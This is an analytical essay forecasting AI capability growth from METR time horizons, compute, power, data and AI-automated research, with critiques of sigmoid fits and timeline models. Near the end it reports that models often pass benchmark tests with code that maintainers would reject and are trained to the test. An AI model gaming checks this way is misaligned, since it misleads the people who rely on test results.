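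Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. They don't state the unit, but they must have measured horizons in minutes, because in hours the typical error would be longer than any horizon in the data. Taking the square root of each figure gives a typical error of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

Scoring both curves in minutes favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for a model with a 4-minute horizon and also 20% too low for one with a 160-minute horizon. In logarithms, the two misses count equally. In minutes, the squared errors are 0.64 and 1,024, so the second miss counts 1,600 times as much. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore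 be far off for GPT-2 with almost no effect on its total error, provided that it passes close to the models of 2025. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues scored both curves on data that had been used to fit them.

They also fitted a second model, in which reasoning is a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

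Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a curve over time. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for the two curves. Sigmoids gave an error of 203.69, flexible splines 511.80 and exponentials 2,874.67. In the sigmoid fit, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026.

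These errors mean little, as the 2,874.67 shows. If γ₂ is close to zero, the version with exponentials becomes METR's curve, so if both had been fitted to the same target, its error could not have been higher than 339.93. Its error was eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' passes and fails on individual tasks, then measured its error in minutes.

The date for the base ability also depends heavily on the assumed shapes. Nearly every model on their list after October 2024 is a reasoning model, so the data from then on contain almost nothing that could distinguish a better base from better reasoning.

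### The theorem

Ge and colleagues back the second model with a proof. They multiply k sigmoids together, with midpoints spaced evenly at α, 2α and so on:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before any component nears its midpoint, each one grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each time a component levels off, the growth rate drops by about 1, but the product keeps growing until the last component has levelled off. With three components, a product that doubled every 4 months at first would later double every 6 months, then every 12, and then stop growing.

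So growth can stay roughly exponential for a long time even if each technology behind it eventually plateaus. On this view, extending METR's line means betting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time, as reasoning did when the gains from larger models faded. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to estimate the odds of another breakthrough.

The theorem assumes, but doesn't show, that capability is a product of sigmoids. It also assumes that every component is present from the start, which means that growth is fastest at the beginning and the doubling time can only lengthen. But METR's doubling time has shortened, from 196 days over the whole period to 131 days since 2023. A product of sigmoids can produce this only if a new component starts partway through, which the regression allows but the theorem doesn't cover.

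The paper's abstract says that the data "does not support exponential growth", and its conclusion describes progress as plateauing or possibly linear. In between, the paper calls continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint", admits that the errors are not a fair comparison, and says that it aims to show how fragile the forecasts are rather than offer its own. It makes a good case that the forecasts are fragile. The identification problem is real, and METR had dismissed the sigmoid too quickly. But the paper's fits could not provide the evidence needed for the claim in the abstract.

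### What the next models scored

With a midpoint of 6 June 2025, the curve's ceiling is twice its value on that date. GPT-5 came out two months later and had a horizon of 138 minutes on the older tasks. If the curve passed close to that point, its value in June was lower, so the ceiling is below about 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had arguably reached it before the preprint appeared. Anthropic released the model five days after the last model on Ge and colleagues' list, and in December 2025 METR published an estimate of its time horizon, 289 minutes on the older tasks. But METR later noted that the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times that estimate, so the figure is weak evidence.

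METR published its estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, and corrected it on 3 March. The fitting program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and lengthened the strongest models' 50% horizons. METR's corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes, more than twice the implied ceiling.

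This comparison calls for some caution because METR had changed its tasks in between. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same increase would raise the ceiling to about 7 hours, which is above the 5.3-hour lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's Alexander Barry corrected for noisy task lengths and got figures between 5 and 8 hours, depending on which curve he used and whether he included all the tasks or only the private ones. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein also stressed how imprecise the estimate was. The Opus 4.6 result suggests that the June 2025 midpoint was wrong but doesn't quite disprove it.

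Cotra relied less on the 12-hour figure than on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest software tasks at least some of the time. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. These projects would take a person weeks or months, though they had unusually exact specifications.

Later models settled the question. By November 2026, the best ones could reportedly finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, or a work week. No plausible error in the human completion times or change in the choice of tasks would reduce that to 7 hours.

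The two-part model is harder to rule out, because its forecast roughly matched METR's trend line until about 3 July 2026. If GPT-5's 138-minute horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 400 minutes by that date. Both of the model's components would then be past their midpoints, so the horizon could at most roughly double from there, to about 13 hours on the older tasks or perhaps 20 on the January ones. A 40-hour horizon is twice the higher figure, so the forecast looks too low, but a twofold error across two changes of tasks isn't conclusive.

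### Birth rates, solar panels and aeroplanes

Scott Alexander gave the preprint first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". In his May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he accepts that every exponential ends but denies that it tends to end just when somebody analyses it.

Third place in his hall of fame goes to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The projections kept showing the fall levelling off, while the actual rates kept going down. Second place goes to annual forecasts of solar power, which expected new installations to stay flat or even shrink, year after year, while they went on growing. (Alexander credits these to a "World Energy Organization". The abbreviation on the chart, WEO, normally stands for the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*.)

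He also gives the airspeed record as an example of a real plateau. It rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last set the current record of about 3,500 km/h in 1976, and nobody has had enough reason to pay for a successor.

That is very close to Ge and colleagues' theorem. Both sides see technical progress as a stack of S-curves, but they disagree about whether to expect another one. In aviation, an engineer could have estimated the limit of the last engine and an economist could have seen that no buyer wanted a faster plane, but they could not have learned either fact from the speed records alone.

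The birth rate and solar cases carry less weight, because Alexander picked them as examples of failed predictions. If somebody predicts every year that a twenty-year trend is about to level off, the first nineteen predictions will be wrong and the last will be right. Collecting the nineteen shows that premature predictions are common, but not that the next one will be premature. Alexander mentions that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year.

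### Where the 22% comes from

Someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend still needs a default expectation. Alexander illustrates his with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should expect only the second to erupt within the hour, because arriving in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait would be an extraordinary coincidence.

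The same reasoning gives the formula that the regulator used earlier to judge an 18-month rule. Suppose that a trend lasts L years in all and we look at it at a random moment, T years after it began. The fraction T/L is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

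1 − T/(T + t)

For a trend that began in 2019, T is 7. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half when t equals T, hence the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

The result depends on when the clock starts, and several dates are defensible.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Break within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
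|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT | 9 | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| 2023, when METR's faster trend begins | 4 | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 2 | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| October 2025, when Anthropic's pace picked up | 1 | 50% | 67% | 83% |

The last row uses METR's estimate, which Mowshowitz reports, that Anthropic has since progressed at about twice its earlier rate.

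Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary start. By his own wording, the count should begin when the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's comparison of curves found a change when reasoning models arrived. That makes September 2024 a better start than 2019, and it raises the two-year risk from 22% to about 50%. The 50% is the chance that a line fitted to recent models stops working, whether because progress slows down or because it speeds up. The formula doesn't give separate odds for each, though the last two changes were both accelerations.

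A deeper objection is that people don't examine AI at random moments. They ask whether a trend will last when it has become large enough to worry them. If the number of people asking doubled every year, about half of the questions would come in the trend's final year, and the rule would greatly overestimate how much longer the trend would continue. People also ask when progress seems to have stalled, as it did in early 2024, which would push the error toward underestimating. Exponential growth in spending and electricity use also depletes the supplies it depends on, and seven more years would cost enormously more than the last seven.

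One success or failure can't settle whether the rule works. In 1966 the airspeed record had been rising for about sixty years, so the rule gave a 14% chance that the trend would end within ten years. It did end in that time, as about one in seven such trends should if the rule is right.

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either offer a model of what drives progress or accept the default. That is fair, but anyone who projects a straight line five years ahead needs a model too, because by this rule the projection has about even odds of failing.

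### What a real plateau would look like

On a logarithmic chart, a plateau would appear as a series of new models that fall further and further below the extended trend line. One disappointing release is not enough to show a plateau, and neither is a smaller gain on a benchmark where scores are already close to the maximum.

The usual chart of record-setting models can hide a plateau. If progress stopped completely, new models would set records only occasionally, by luck, and the chart would get almost no new points. A search for a plateau should therefore include every major release from the leading companies, whether or not it set a record.

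If a major model appears every two months and the trend line doubles every 131 days, the line rises by a factor of 1.38 between releases. If progress stopped completely, the third new model would fall below the line by a factor of 2.6. If the pace only halved, it would take six models to open the same gap. A shortfall stands out once it is larger than the measurement error, so the number of releases needed to detect a slowdown depends on how good the tasks are.

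| Upper end of METR's interval | Releases needed after a full stop | Releases needed if the pace halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times the estimate (Opus 4.5, January 2026 tasks) | 3 (6 months) | 6 (12 months) |
| 4.4 times (Opus 4.5, older tasks) | 5 (10 months) | 10 (20 months) |
| 5.5 times (Opus 4.6, January 2026 tasks) | 6 (12 months) | 11 (22 months) |

These figures are rough. The models take the same tasks, so they share some of the error, and comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. But the table leaves out uncertainty in the slope of the old line, which can change by a factor of two depending on the choice of starting year alone.

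History suggests waiting longer than the first column of results. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the best horizon grew by less than half, while even the slow 196-day trend would have multiplied it by 4.5. Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers thought progress was levelling off. A rule that declares a plateau after six months would have declared one before the horizon rose twelvefold. A sensible rule would require a shortfall longer than that 14-month lull, or at least seven releases at the pace assumed here.

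The shortfall should also show up on more than one measure, because a saturated test can produce a plateau even when capability is still rising. Nguyen and Fithian think there may be a stretch beyond 30 hours where difficulty rises steeply, which would also produce a plateau. Their ability scores, or the Epoch Capabilities Index, would help distinguish such a stretch from a real slowdown, provided the underlying tests were not saturated.

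Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can judge whether AI is "hitting the wall", because that would require a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, and no measure of AI has one. His argument holds for slowdowns. If a model's horizon goes from 10 hours to 20 and then to 30, progress is steady in hours but slowing in doublings, and we can't tell from the data which description is correct. The argument doesn't hold for a complete stop, because if new models no longer beat old ones at anything, every scale that ranks them correctly will show it. A company with a threshold in hours doesn't need equal units either, only a reliable way to tell whether a model has crossed it.

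No such shortfall is visible at the end of 2026. The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is shorter than the 131 days that METR measured in January, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as improving rapidly.

A smooth sigmoid, though, is hard to tell from an exponential until very late. Even with the tighter interval, the horizon must first pass about 56% of the ceiling, and by then it can't double again. If the software company's ceiling is 300 hours, today's 40-hour horizon is only 13% below where an exponential would have put it, and the company won't be able to detect the bend until the horizon is near 170 hours. To find out earlier, it has to examine the chips, money and data that the growth depends on.

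## Check the inputs that drive the trend

A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes roughly two years to build. A company that wants one running at the end of 2028 has to start about now, and building sites that size are hard to hide. Observers can therefore see growth in computing capacity coming, but they can't get the same warning from the capability curve. Early results don't separate the height of a sigmoid's ceiling from the date of its midpoint, as the last section's formula showed. A limit on chips, power or money provides evidence about both from outside the curve.

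Forecasters still have to predict what capability the inputs will produce. This is harder than forecasting the inputs themselves, because developers keep finding new ways to use the same inputs.

### Chips and training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. It also reports that each year developers spend 3.5 times as much on training and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance. Multiplying these two figures gives 5.2, which accounts for the growth in compute.

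The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used for training. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Training has outpaced supply partly because a few developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had under half.

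A developer's computing power cannot grow faster than the world's indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At those rates, a developer's share of world capacity grows by a factor of 1.54 a year. If all five developers grew this fast from a combined share of one half, they would have every AI chip in the world after about 1.6 years, in the middle of 2027. OpenAI alone, starting from an eighth, could continue at this rate for nearly five years.

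Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, though any year from 2025 to 2029 is plausible. Beyond that length, developers usually do better to start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

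The largest sites point the same way. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is 2.5 times as much in 14 months, which is fast, but well short of 5-fold a year. (Developers can spread one training run over several sites, so this isn't a hard limit.)

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth would soon slow because investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars would build in stages and wait to see the returns, and because each tenfold increase in scale takes longer to deliver than the last. The dashboard doesn't show this slowdown yet, and it describes the trends as apparently set to continue through 2030. The chip figures make it hard to believe that the 5-fold rate will last that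 long. Growth of around 2.5-fold a year, in line with supply, seems a sensible assumption for the late 2020s.

### Power, permits and money

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Three more years of tripling would take it to 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, enough for 40 million homes, which is more than a quarter of all American homes. One company could conceivably secure that much, but several could not do so at once without a huge programme of new power stations.

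Local politics can delay new data centres. In local ballots in November 2026, many Americans voted against them. These votes don't cap the national total, because a project restricted in one place can move to the next county or abroad. But if opposition delayed new capacity everywhere by a year, the world would have 2.6 times less of it than planned on any given date.

Money could run out sooner than electricity. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than 4% of current US GDP.

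Whether investors will pay depends largely on sales, which have kept up so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold, though that figure is shaky because it extrapolates from a few good months. Much of the rise came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year, while OpenAI's grew 3- to 4-fold. Still, it is hard to argue that capital will run short while customers' spending is growing faster than spending on chips.

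### Running short of text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its current form. He said that computing power keeps growing but the supply of training data does not, because there is only one internet.

Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. The size of the stock is uncertain, but training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a stock ten times larger would last only about two and a half years longer.

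*Slowdown After 2028* combines this with the limits on chips. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that pace, matching the advance from about six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years, with no fresh supply of natural text.

Sutskever may well be right about text, but capabilities haven't plateaued. Developers turned to reinforcement learning, which relies less on human writing because a computer can check the model's answers.

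That works for mathematics and programming, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that much other work needs data that only real use can provide. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his discussion with Cotra, she illustrates this view with an agent that books travel. The agent has to learn from failures in the real world, but customers don't want it to fail on their bookings. Narayanan accepts most of her summary and sees no sign that more computing power alone will make agents reliable.

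Cotra replied that skills might transfer from games, code and simulations, where practice is easy to get. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would be strong evidence against his view. The evidence since then is mixed. Horizons on software tasks have risen sharply, but METR measured far shorter ones for operating a computer through its screen. His speed limit remains plausible for messy work, and we can't test it by projecting software horizons.

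### Practice and longer answers

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the newer methods will also run into limits. He uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare the benchmark gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning with the gains from letting the finished model reason for longer. He finds that reinforcement learning compute must rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in reasoning.

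Developers could make such large increases at first because they started from very little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it 50-fold by giving it half the budget. By Ord's exchange rate, that is equivalent to letting the model reason about seven times longer (roughly the square root of 50). After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of increase for only one or two years.

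That period is nearly over, and horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* offers one reason. The data on reinforcement learning are thin, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since the early reasoning models that Ord studied.

Ord thinks most gains from this approach already come from longer reasoning, and he expects the same of further gains if reinforcement learning stops producing improvements. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he says that the growth of pre-training stalled and that developers have since relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This matters to buyers because longer reasoning adds a cost every time the model runs, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

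Suppose an agent's attempt at a 40-hour programming task costs $1 in computing time, and a programmer would charge $4,000 for the same work. Developers could multiply the agent's reasoning by 1,000, and the attempt would still cost only $1,000. Another tenfold increase would raise the cost to $10,000, more than the programmer charges. So longer reasoning can keep a capability trend going for a while after the agent's work has become too expensive for a firm to buy.

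Epoch AI replies that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. This resolves the cost concern for anyone who can wait a year, but not for a forecaster who wants to know what the best model will cost on its release date. Capacity for running agents, at least, grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while the chips it depends on increased 2.6-fold.

### "Scaling is dead"

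Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Transformer gives two reasons why this 2025 stall in pre-training might not mean that progress was ending, as headlines about the death of scaling suggested. Even the richest companies had to wait for data centres, and researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead."

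Someone forecasting from pre-training compute alone would have predicted a slowdown just as progress sped up. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Gary Marcus claims that pure scaling failed to produce AGI. He could be right that scaling alone was yielding less, since the gains since 2024 came from a change of method as well as from more compute. But time horizons, which measure what models can do regardless of how developers made them, kept rising.

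Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, offered an argument that would apply to longer reasoning too. A language model writes one token at a time. If each has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays right is

(1 − e)^n

With one such error in every 1,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 tries. LeCun concluded that models of this type were doomed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it, as one did with the riddle about the coffee bean, and agents can run their code and fix what breaks. Models that complete a week's programming have to fix their own mistakes. The difficulty LeCun identified is real, since success still falls as tasks get longer, but it didn't set a fixed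 limit on the length of task a model can complete.

### What a compute slowdown would do

The simplest way to turn inputs into a forecast is to assume that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of effective compute. In logarithms, the growth rates of raw compute and of algorithms add:

new doubling time = old doubling time × (ln C + ln A) / (ln C′ + ln A)

C is the yearly growth factor for compute, C′ is the factor after the slowdown, and A is the factor for algorithms.

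The newest rates are 5 for compute and a doubling time of about 110 days. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reasonable figure of 3.5 for algorithms. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, better chips would still give them about 1.5 times as much compute each year.

1. Today, ln 5 + ln 3.5 = 1.61 + 1.25 = 2.86.
2. After the slowdown, ln 1.5 + ln 3.5 = 0.41 + 1.25 = 1.66.
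3. The doubling time becomes 110 × 2.86 / 1.66 = 190 days.

With the slightly older rates of 4.5 for compute and 3 for algorithms, the doubling time lengthens from 131 to 227 days, which is almost the same proportion as with the newer rates.

This calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old pace, which is doubtful, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and his co-authors, one of whom works at METR, describe the process with a standard equation from the economics of research:

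dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the time horizon grows half as fast.

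They also sketch a version in which researchers' labour counts alongside experiments. Using estimates for OpenAI, including staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The table applies all three assumptions to the current rates.

| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms improve regardless | Algorithms need compute and researchers | Algorithms need only compute |
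|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (today) | 110 days | 110 days | 110 days |
| 2.5× (growth in chip sales) | 145 days | 177 days | 193 days |
| 1.5× (better chips only) | 190 days | 319 days | 437 days |

The software company needs the best horizon to rise from 40 hours to 400, or 3.3 doublings. At today's pace, that happens in November 2027. Under the strictest assumption, it happens in August 2028 if compute grows 2.5-fold, and in November 2030 if compute grows 1.5-fold. The two later dates are too pessimistic because they are calculated as if the slowdown starts immediately, and developers have already ordered next year's chips.

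Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and horizons in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their algorithms but differ in size. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against training compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

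That slope fits the long-run trend better than the recent one. Multiplying it by 2.86 gives a doubling time of about 195 days, close to METR's long-run figure of 196. To get 110 days from the same slope, algorithms would have to improve about 32-fold a year. This is possible, since the 95% interval around the estimate of 3.5 runs from about 2 to 37. When Ho and colleagues compared individual models directly, they got anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of around 10, and called the method quite unreliable. People know less about the improvement in algorithms than about any other input. If algorithms do improve 32-fold a year and need no extra compute to do so, a fall in compute growth to 2.5-fold a year would only lengthen the doubling time to 127 days.

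Whitfill and colleagues also forecast progress from OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moved their date for one-month tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay was seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the time before it falls in the slow period. Their dates already look much too late. They started from a seven-month doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, about two doublings beyond the 40 hours reported this November, so at 110 days per doubling, one-month tasks would arrive in mid-2027. Their rule about proportions could still be right, since compute growth hasn't slowed yet.

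*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a different reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow if growth in compute slows. Some improvements save far more compute in large models than in small ones. The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two of these improvements, the switch to the transformer design that language models now use and a better balance between model size and data. As models grew each year, the same ideas saved more compute, which looked like a steady flow of new ideas. If models stopped growing, part of the measured progress would stop too.

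### When AI does the research

The same equation allows for acceleration if AI can supply research labour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow horizon growth somewhat, but that substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours.

They have now reportedly reached that length, and METR has looked for the effect at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

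Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

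METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottlenecks to progress.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need here. METR could see the evidence and took no payment, so its judgement deserves weight, but the numbers an outsider can examine are 1.4 and 1.9. The effect also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from before the data included the latest internal models.

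A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms have to make up the whole difference, and she puts their acceleration at 2 to 3 times. (With the rates of 5 and 3.5 used above, a full doubling would need 3.3 times.) If labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen 4- to 9-fold. She raises this to about 10-fold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of 12-fold, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's chain of assumptions could easily be out by a factor of two.

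This fits poorly with the right-hand column of the table. If experiments were the only limit on algorithmic progress, extra labour couldn't have doubled the pace while compute grew as before.

Whether the acceleration will reinforce itself depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a big rise in labour. The third looks a little stronger to him. On the second, he thinks the report rules out the view that a shortage of experiments makes extra labour nearly useless, but not the view that the shortage will limit the gains from extra labour later. Algorithms that work only at larger scale could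 also slow the loop.

His conclusion is that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected, but that a runaway acceleration "still could go either way." The version of the research equation with labour in it shows how demanding the condition is. If AI does the research and compute stays fixed, progress keeps speeding up only when

φ × α × (λ/β) > 1

The three factors correspond to Davidson's stages. φ is the percentage rise in research labour from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, α is labour's share in research effort, and λ/β is the percentage gain in efficiency that 1% more effort eventually brings. Whitfill and colleagues used estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, so φ must exceed 1.57 for the product of the three to exceed 1. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to nearly triple the supply of research labour. If labour and experiments count equally, as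 in Cotra's calculation, the supply would have to more than quadruple. No public data measure φ precisely enough to show whether AI exceeds the threshold.

### A model that was surprised

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds this loop into a simulation. Its model projects effective compute and estimates when it will reach the level needed for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding. At first the group set that level from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. In August they added two other ways to set it, AI companies' revenue and the speedup that engineers get from AI, which they prefer.

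The forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

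They then forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about AI's effect on their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of automating research tasks | Late 2027 |
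| Extend the extra research speedup from each point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulation runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods use the same evidence from one company. The last row is also somewhat suspect. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model may well be wrong, and the few runs that matched needn't be right about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong. When they also required the runs to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later. They all now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

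An ordinary planner can use METR's estimate without accepting any of those dates. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time lengthens by a factor of 1.3 if algorithms improve regardless of compute, or 1.6 if they need both compute and researchers. A 1.7-fold speedup from AI would fully offset either slowdown, but not a fall to 1.5-fold growth if algorithms need compute. Some of that speedup may also already be included in the 110 days. The software company should keep late 2027 as its central date and treat 2028 as quite likely. It should move the date later if chip sales start growing more slowly than 2.5-fold a year, which would be visible in quarterly figures well before it was visible in the models.

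## Check the projected capability against real work

A model with a 40-hour time horizon and METR's usual slope should complete about nine in ten tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks in October 2026, when the company's researchers were assigning the work. The software company's late-2027 date therefore assumes that ten times METR's current horizon would be enough for its own two-week tickets, which nobody has shown yet.

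### Why test tasks flatter models

Suppose a ticket at the company reads "fix the export bug the Leeds client complained about". The same job written as a test task would name the file, describe the error and specify the correct output. The programmer who gets the real ticket knows which client it means and remembers that last year's fix broke the invoices, but the model has to find all this out or guess.

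Thomas Kwa's January note for METR lists missing context and vague goals among the ways real work differs from METR's tasks. Every METR task is also self-contained and includes no conversation with a human, while most jobs that take months involve other people. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

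Automatic scoring adds another bias, because a program checks only what its author thought to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a METR note reporting that software maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

Developers also train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to a school teaching to the exam. Kwa concludes that test makers could avoid overestimating real-world performance only by building more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

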